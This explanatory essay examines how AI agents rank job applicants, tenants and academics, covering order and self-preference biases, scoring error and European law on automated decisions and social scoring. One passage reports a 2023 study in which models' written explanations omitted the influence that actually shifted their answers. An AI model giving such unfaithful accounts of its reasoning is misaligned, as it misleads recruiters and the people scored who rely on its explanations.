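*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that models preferred résumés they had generated over equivalent ones written by people, even after controlling for quality. The effect was stronger in larger models, perhaps because they are more sensitive to a style like their own. If this holds in real hiring, candidates could gain an advantage by guessing which model an employer uses and having it rewrite their résumés. Laura Brandt, who writes her own résumé, would be marked down for a reason unrelated to her teaching.

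### Who comes first in the prompt

The order in which a model reads candidates affects which one it chooses. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made markedly different choices when the same candidates appeared in a different order. GPT-4 was often almost certain of its choice, although the researchers had tried to make the candidates equally attractive.

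Long lists probably make this worse. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (September 2026) tested models on sets of up to 160 options and found that their picks moved towards the front as the sets grew, although the correct answers were spread evenly. Reversing the labels showed that the order itself was the main cause. The options were not job applicants, but a recruiter with 160 applications faces a similar task. If the recruiter's software lists candidates alphabetically, Laura Brandt has an unearned advantage over someone called Young.

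Order effects are easier to reduce than most biases. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that queries the model several times and combines the answers, shuffling the candidates each time so that each one is sometimes near the front of the list.

### Where unfair rankings come from

An agent can give credit only for what it finds on the web, so the rival with the leadership blog has an advantage over Laura. The audits' poor results for early-career physicists suggest that people with short records are also at a disadvantage.

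**Shared names.** Merging two people's records can help as well as harm the person being ranked. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues found that models recommended unusually productive and highly cited scholars to users who said they were in Japan. They suggest that databases had merged researchers whose names look identical in the Latin alphabet, crediting one apparent person with the work of many. OpenAlex, a database the audits used, is far from perfect at telling authors apart. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) cites a benchmark in which OpenAlex scored about 0.82 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

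Shared names also affect the audits. Espín-Noboa and Méndez counted a recommendation as real if any physicist had that name, so an invented expert with a common name would count as real. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes two invented experts, "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen", who appear as co-authors on publications because models keep producing their names.

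An agent that ranks people may count missing information against them. Suppose it gives up to 20 points on each of five criteria. Laura gets 16 on four of them, and the agent finds nothing about the fifth. Her total is 64 out of 100 if the agent records a zero, or 80 if it leaves the criterion out and rescales. Either score could be wrong, but the zero penalizes her for what the agent didn't find. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that leaving the name off a résumé also changed some scores. One Claude model rated a well-qualified résumé higher with a name than without one, while a Gemini model rated a weak résumé lower when it had a name.

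A candidate can't respond to a standard she hasn't been told about, and the recruiter may not know about it either. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) describes a way to detect one such standard. The researchers change only the signals of authority attached to a paper, so any change in the model's recommendation must come from those signals. The study also cites earlier work in which models that reviewed papers put prestige ahead of merit. A model that ranks people could likewise give weight to a famous employer or university when the recruiter asked only about teaching.

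Terms such as "influential" and "leadership potential" have no agreed scale. A model can still score one candidate 70 and another 68, and a recruiter who sees such precise scores may assume they are based on measurement.

### How often 68 beats 70

Suppose that suitability for the job really is a number, and that Laura's true score is 70 and her rival's is 68. The agent's estimate of each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two thirds of its estimates fall within 5 points of the truth. The difference between the two estimates then has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1. The rival comes out ahead whenever that difference falls below zero:

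P(wrong order) = Φ(−2 / 7.1) ≈ 0.39

Here Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. The agent ranks the weaker candidate first about 39 percent of the time, not much better than the 50 percent expected from chance.

A range that contains the true score 95 percent of the time extends 9.8 points either way, so estimates of 70 and 68 would have overlapping ranges of about 60 to 80 and 58 to 78. By the same standard, a single run can distinguish two candidates only if their scores are at least about 14 points apart. A recruiter could therefore treat everyone within 14 points of the leader as tied and interview them all. Dividing the whole list into tied groups is harder. If three candidates score 70, 62 and 54, the middle one is tied with both of the others, but those two are 16 points apart and so are not tied with each other.

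Averaging several runs reduces random error but not an error that every run shares. If the scores from single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of *n* independent runs has a standard deviation of 5/√*n*, so averaging 25 runs reduces it to 1 point. But suppose Laura should score 70 and her rival 68, and the agent always takes 4 points off Laura's score because it finds little about her online. Her estimates then centre on 66, and more runs make the agent more likely to rank her below her rival.

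| Runs averaged | Wrong order, random error only | Wrong order, with 4 points always taken off Laura |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 61% |
| 4 | 29% | 71% |
| 25 | 8% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

A bias changes a ranking only if it affects some people more than others. Using several models reduces this problem only if they make different mistakes, but all six models in the first physics audit underrepresented people with Asian names.

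A recruiter does not know the standard deviation. She can estimate part of it by running the agent ten times on the same candidates, changing things that should not matter, such as their order or the wording of the request. If the scores for one candidate range from 61 to 78, a two-point lead means little. If the scores hardly change, the agent is consistent but may still be wrong, as Mixtral was.

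### Human rankers

Employers' own decisions are a poor standard for judging whether a model is fair. In a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, according to Gao and colleagues, résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more calls from employers than identical ones with Black-sounding names. Researchers later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. Gao and colleagues put the gap within employers in that later experiment at 1.6 percentage points. The experiment's headline figure was 2.1 points, almost the same as the gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of the newer models did better than the companies on this measure, although the models were judging invented profiles and, unlike employers, had no limit on how many they could approve.

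Human judgments also vary at random. In 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two independent committees judge the same 882 papers, and they disagreed on 23 percent of them. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Judging papers is comparable to judging people, though not the same, and the committees consisted of experts.

If hundreds of employers use the same model, an applicant it underrates may face the same error at all of them, whereas an applicant rejected by one prejudiced recruiter can try another company. But a model is much easier to test than a recruiter. An auditor can submit the same résumé under a thousand names in an afternoon, while the experiment on American companies needed tens of thousands of applications.

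The person reviewing a model's ranking may simply follow it, even though employers often say that a person makes the final decision. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which people followed biased AI hiring recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. A recruiter who ranks the candidates before seeing the model's scores would at least have an independent judgment to compare with them.

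## Credit scores and social scoring in European law

Companies have used computers to rate strangers for loans for decades, so Europe's leading rulings on automated scores come from credit. In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA places each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the others did. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not reveal which details it used or how it weighted them, saying this was a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. Eightfold and Workday likewise say that employers make the decisions.

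The regulator in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ appealed, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that producing a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

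The main argument was that any other answer would leave a gap. If only the bank were treated as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, even though it knows how the score was produced. Any duty to explain would fall on the bank, which generally wouldn't know.

The ruling's scope is limited because it depends on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that a low score leads banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court of Justice set no minimum for how often a score must decide the outcome, so it is unclear whether a score that does so in six cases out of ten would count.

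On the same day, the judges decided a second case about SCHUFA, which had kept records of people's discharge from their remaining debts for three years, although the public insolvency register deleted them after six months. The CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) states that keeping the records longer than the public register does breaks the GDPR. A company that sells dossiers could face the same objection if it keeps a copy of a notice after the official register has deleted it.

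### Article 22, condition by condition

Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met. First, there must be a decision, a term the judges read broadly enough to include a calculated probability. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate, for example, someone's work, reliability, health or behaviour. Third, the decision must have legal effects for the person or affect them "similarly significantly". The GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting without any human intervention.

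In SCHUFA the judges applied the second condition to the score, not to the bank's procedure. A case therefore doesn't fall outside Article 22 just because a bank employee signs the refusal. The Dutch government read the ruling this way in a letter published by the Dutch parliament.

If all three conditions hold, Article 22 forbids the decision unless one of three exceptions applies. The ban applies even if the person does not object. The table uses the example of a landlord who lets an agent choose his tenant.

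| Exception | What it requires | Could the landlord use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The automated decision is necessary for making or performing a contract with the person | Doubtful, because he could read the applications himself |
| Law | EU or national law authorizes the decision and protects the person's rights | Only if his country has passed such a law |
| Explicit consent | The person expressly agrees | Doubtful, because applicants who refuse may lose the flat |

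Even then, the person can give her own view, contest the result and demand that a human step in. A decision based on sensitive data also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most fully automated decisions as long as these safeguards exist, and keeps the stricter rule mainly for sensitive data. British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA ruling because it came after Brexit.

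### What a scored person can ask

An Austrian customer, CK, wanted a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The operator turned her down because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had found that she couldn't afford it. When she asked why, the agency sent her information that showed very good credit standing, and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough, but the agency supplied nothing more, and CK went back to court to have the ruling enforced.

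An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the woman who had been scored should get the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert thought the agency should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

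In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that the company must explain, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can see which of her data it used and how. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step is enough, because few people could understand either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, CK might learn that she would have passed with two more years at the same address.

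A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much she may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, and the judges held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. The same procedure protects other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list.

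### Can an agent explain its ranking?

A credit agency's formula gives the same result each time it receives the same data, but an agent reads free text, and its scores can change from one run to the next. It can write a paragraph of reasons, but those reasons may not be what determined the score. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues nudged models towards certain answers, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the correct option was always "A". The models' answers shifted, but their explanations rarely mentioned this influence. A recruiter who passed on an agent's explanation could not be sure that it described the principles actually applied.

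The judges' own suggestion works better. Suppose that Laura wants to know what the 2009 rent order cost her, and that the agent's scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. The recruiter reruns only the scoring, 25 times on the saved pages and 25 times on the same pages without the order. The difference between the two averages has a 95 percent margin of

1.96 × 5 × √(2/25) ≈ 2.8 points

If Laura's score averages 66 with the order and 70 without it, the order very probably lowered her score. A one-point effect would be too small to distinguish from random variation. Testing all 320 statements in a dossier this way would take about 8,000 runs, so someone has to choose which ones to test. A fact is also harder to remove when it appears on several pages.

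This test is possible only if the operator has kept the pages, the instructions and access to the same version of the model. It also shows how the agent usually behaves, while Laura's rank may have come from a single run. If chance put her second, an honest explanation would have to include that, and few employers will want to admit that another run might have put her first. The GDPR's preamble calls for appropriate statistical procedures that keep the risk of error low, and one noisy run hardly meets that standard. An operator could meet the duty by averaging many runs and storing the material from the start, but a recruiter who types five names into a general assistant and keeps only the list could not.

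### Tenants, a shortlist and the "worst" academics

A landlord with one flat and 40 applicants asks an agent to research and rank them, then offers the flat to the person at the top. Although 39 applicants would have lost anyway, the agent alone determined which ones. Losing a home is surely at least as significant as losing a €10 phone contract, so Article 22 applies and the landlord needs one of the exceptions in the table. If he buys the ranking from a tenant-screening company and follows it, that company has also made an automated decision, as SCHUFA did. Interviewing the top five would help only those five, since the agent would still have turned away the other 35.

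A recruiter's shortlist can fall outside Article 22 if human review is meaningful. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), set out conditions for automated selection tools in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), which concerned tax returns and benefit claims. According to a summary in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications, software may select cases for further inquiry if any consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. A recruiter who reads all five candidates' own material, has time to disagree with the agent and sometimes does would probably meet that test. In later guidance, the AP tells organizations to examine the reviewers, the technology and its design, the process and the governance, according to Privacy-Web's *Betere besluitvorming met AI*.

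Proving that human review is real may be harder than arranging it. Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026) reports that in November the Dutch data protection authority (AP) found the tax service unable to show meaningful human intervention in its algorithmic decisions. A recruiter could at least record how often she overrules the agent. If she never overruled it in 50 searches, a court might conclude that she draws strongly on its scores. According to Officiële Bekendmakingen, even the Dutch state's lawyer has advised that the courts have yet to settle several of Article 22's terms.

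The third ranking is a public list of the "worst" academics, which an agent has compiled from student reviews, retractions and social media posts. Article 22 is hard to apply here because the list doesn't refuse anyone anything, and its publisher can say that a human decided to publish it. Still, publication can do serious damage, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts that sharing the result of an automated selection can itself affect someone significantly. The SCHUFA reasoning would fit much better if a university used the list to reject applicants. Otherwise, an academic on the list would do better to challenge its lawful basis or demand that the publisher correct or erase her entry, though the publisher might answer that the list is journalism.

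### A Dutch warning about debt collectors

On 29 October 2026 the AP warned about debt collection agencies' use of AI, after questioning a sample of them. Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026) reports that agencies use AI to estimate the chance of collecting a debt and to search registers and the internet for more about the debtor, including contact details, bank details, business details and social media activity. Such searches are close to what a dossier agent does. Drimble's *Incassobureaus zetten AI in om te bepalen of jij kunt betalen* (2026), which relays a newspaper report, adds that place of residence, credit score and payment history determine whom staff approach first.

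The AP sees a risk of wrong decisions, discrimination and unequal treatment, and wants an accountable human involved in every important decision. Using the estimate to order a call queue may not count as an important decision, but using it to decide who gets a payment plan and who gets a court summons very likely does. The estimate also includes another company's score, so a debtor who wants to understand it may need explanations from two companies. Social media data adds further errors. For example, a holiday photograph may suggest that a debtor has money to spare when a sister paid for the trip.

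### The ban on social scoring

Article 22 regulates decisions, while the EU's AI Act prohibits some scoring systems outright. Since 2 February 2025 nobody may sell or use an AI system for social scoring in the EU, and a company that does so risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has three conditions:

1. The system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time.
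2. It relies on their social behaviour or on personal or personality characteristics, whether known, inferred or predicted.
3. The score leads to worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. Either is enough.

The European Commission confirmed in its February 2025 guidelines that the ban on social scoring covers private companies as well as governments. The ban can also apply when one organization produces the score and another uses it. The Commission's examples of forbidden practices include an insurer using spending data from a bank to set life insurance premiums when the data have no bearing on eligibility. Ordinary credit scoring remains legal if it uses relevant data and follows the other rules. The guidelines don't bind courts.

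Under the third condition, which resembles Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, a landlord may consider unpaid rent. If his agent marks applicants down for their political posts or for how often they go to parties, he is probably using a forbidden system. The ban covers evaluation "over a certain period of time". An agent that reads fifteen years of posts in an afternoon is evaluating fifteen years of behaviour, and if the length of the search counted instead, a company could avoid the ban by working fast. The guidelines do suggest, however, that a single rating from one specific context falls outside the ban.

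A recruiter's shortlist based on teaching records and references falls outside the ban on social scoring. The list of academics meets the first two conditions if it draws on years of posts, but the ban also requires that someone treat the academics worse because of the list, and it is unclear whether public ridicule is enough. The AI Act might also not apply to a hobbyist who compiled the list, because it exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, but the GDPR would still apply.

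### Duties for hiring tools from December 2027

The AI Act bans some systems outright and lets companies sell and use others, classed as high-risk, under strict conditions. High-risk systems include software intended to filter job applications, evaluate candidates or assess creditworthiness. The Act does not list tenant screening as high-risk, but an agent that estimates whether applicants can pay the rent might count as assessing creditworthiness.

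The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works, build in logging and human oversight, and make it suitably accurate. An employer that uses one must follow its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants about it. The act exempts some tools that only do minor preparatory work, but never tools that profile people, so a ranking agent could not qualify.

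The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on a high-risk system's output. This right applies even when the decision is not fully automated, so a candidate rejected after real human review could use it where Article 22 would not help her.

A general assistant is harder to classify because its developer did not design it for hiring. Under the act, someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties. A small recruiting firm that asks such an assistant to rank five teachers may therefore have to manage risks and produce technical documentation for a model whose inner workings it has never seen. The firm could hardly comply, and would be wiser to buy a tool made for hiring.

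These duties do not yet bind employers. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit systems. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) describes strong growth in AI use by both employers and applicants. Until December 2027, applicants will have to rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

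### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR may change too. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as another part of the Digital Omnibus, and they were not yet law in late October 2026. Security.NL's *EU-lidstaten voor het trainen van AI op gegevens van EU-burgers* (2026) reported on 26 October that the member states had agreed on their position in the Council the week before. The Council, the European Parliament and the Commission negotiate such proposals before they can become law.

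One of the amendments would treat the use of personal data to develop or run AI as a legitimate interest. noyb, which opposes it, says companies' interests would automatically outweigh people's rights, even for people who were never their customers. "Automatically" seems too strong for the Commission's original draft, which allowed a person's interests to prevail. The change would still make it easier for a company that runs dossier agents to defend collecting data about strangers.

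The Commission's draft would also rewrite Article 22 to allow a fully automated decision that is necessary for a contract, even if a human could have made it. The landlord would then have a much better claim to the contract exception, although he could have read the 40 applications himself.
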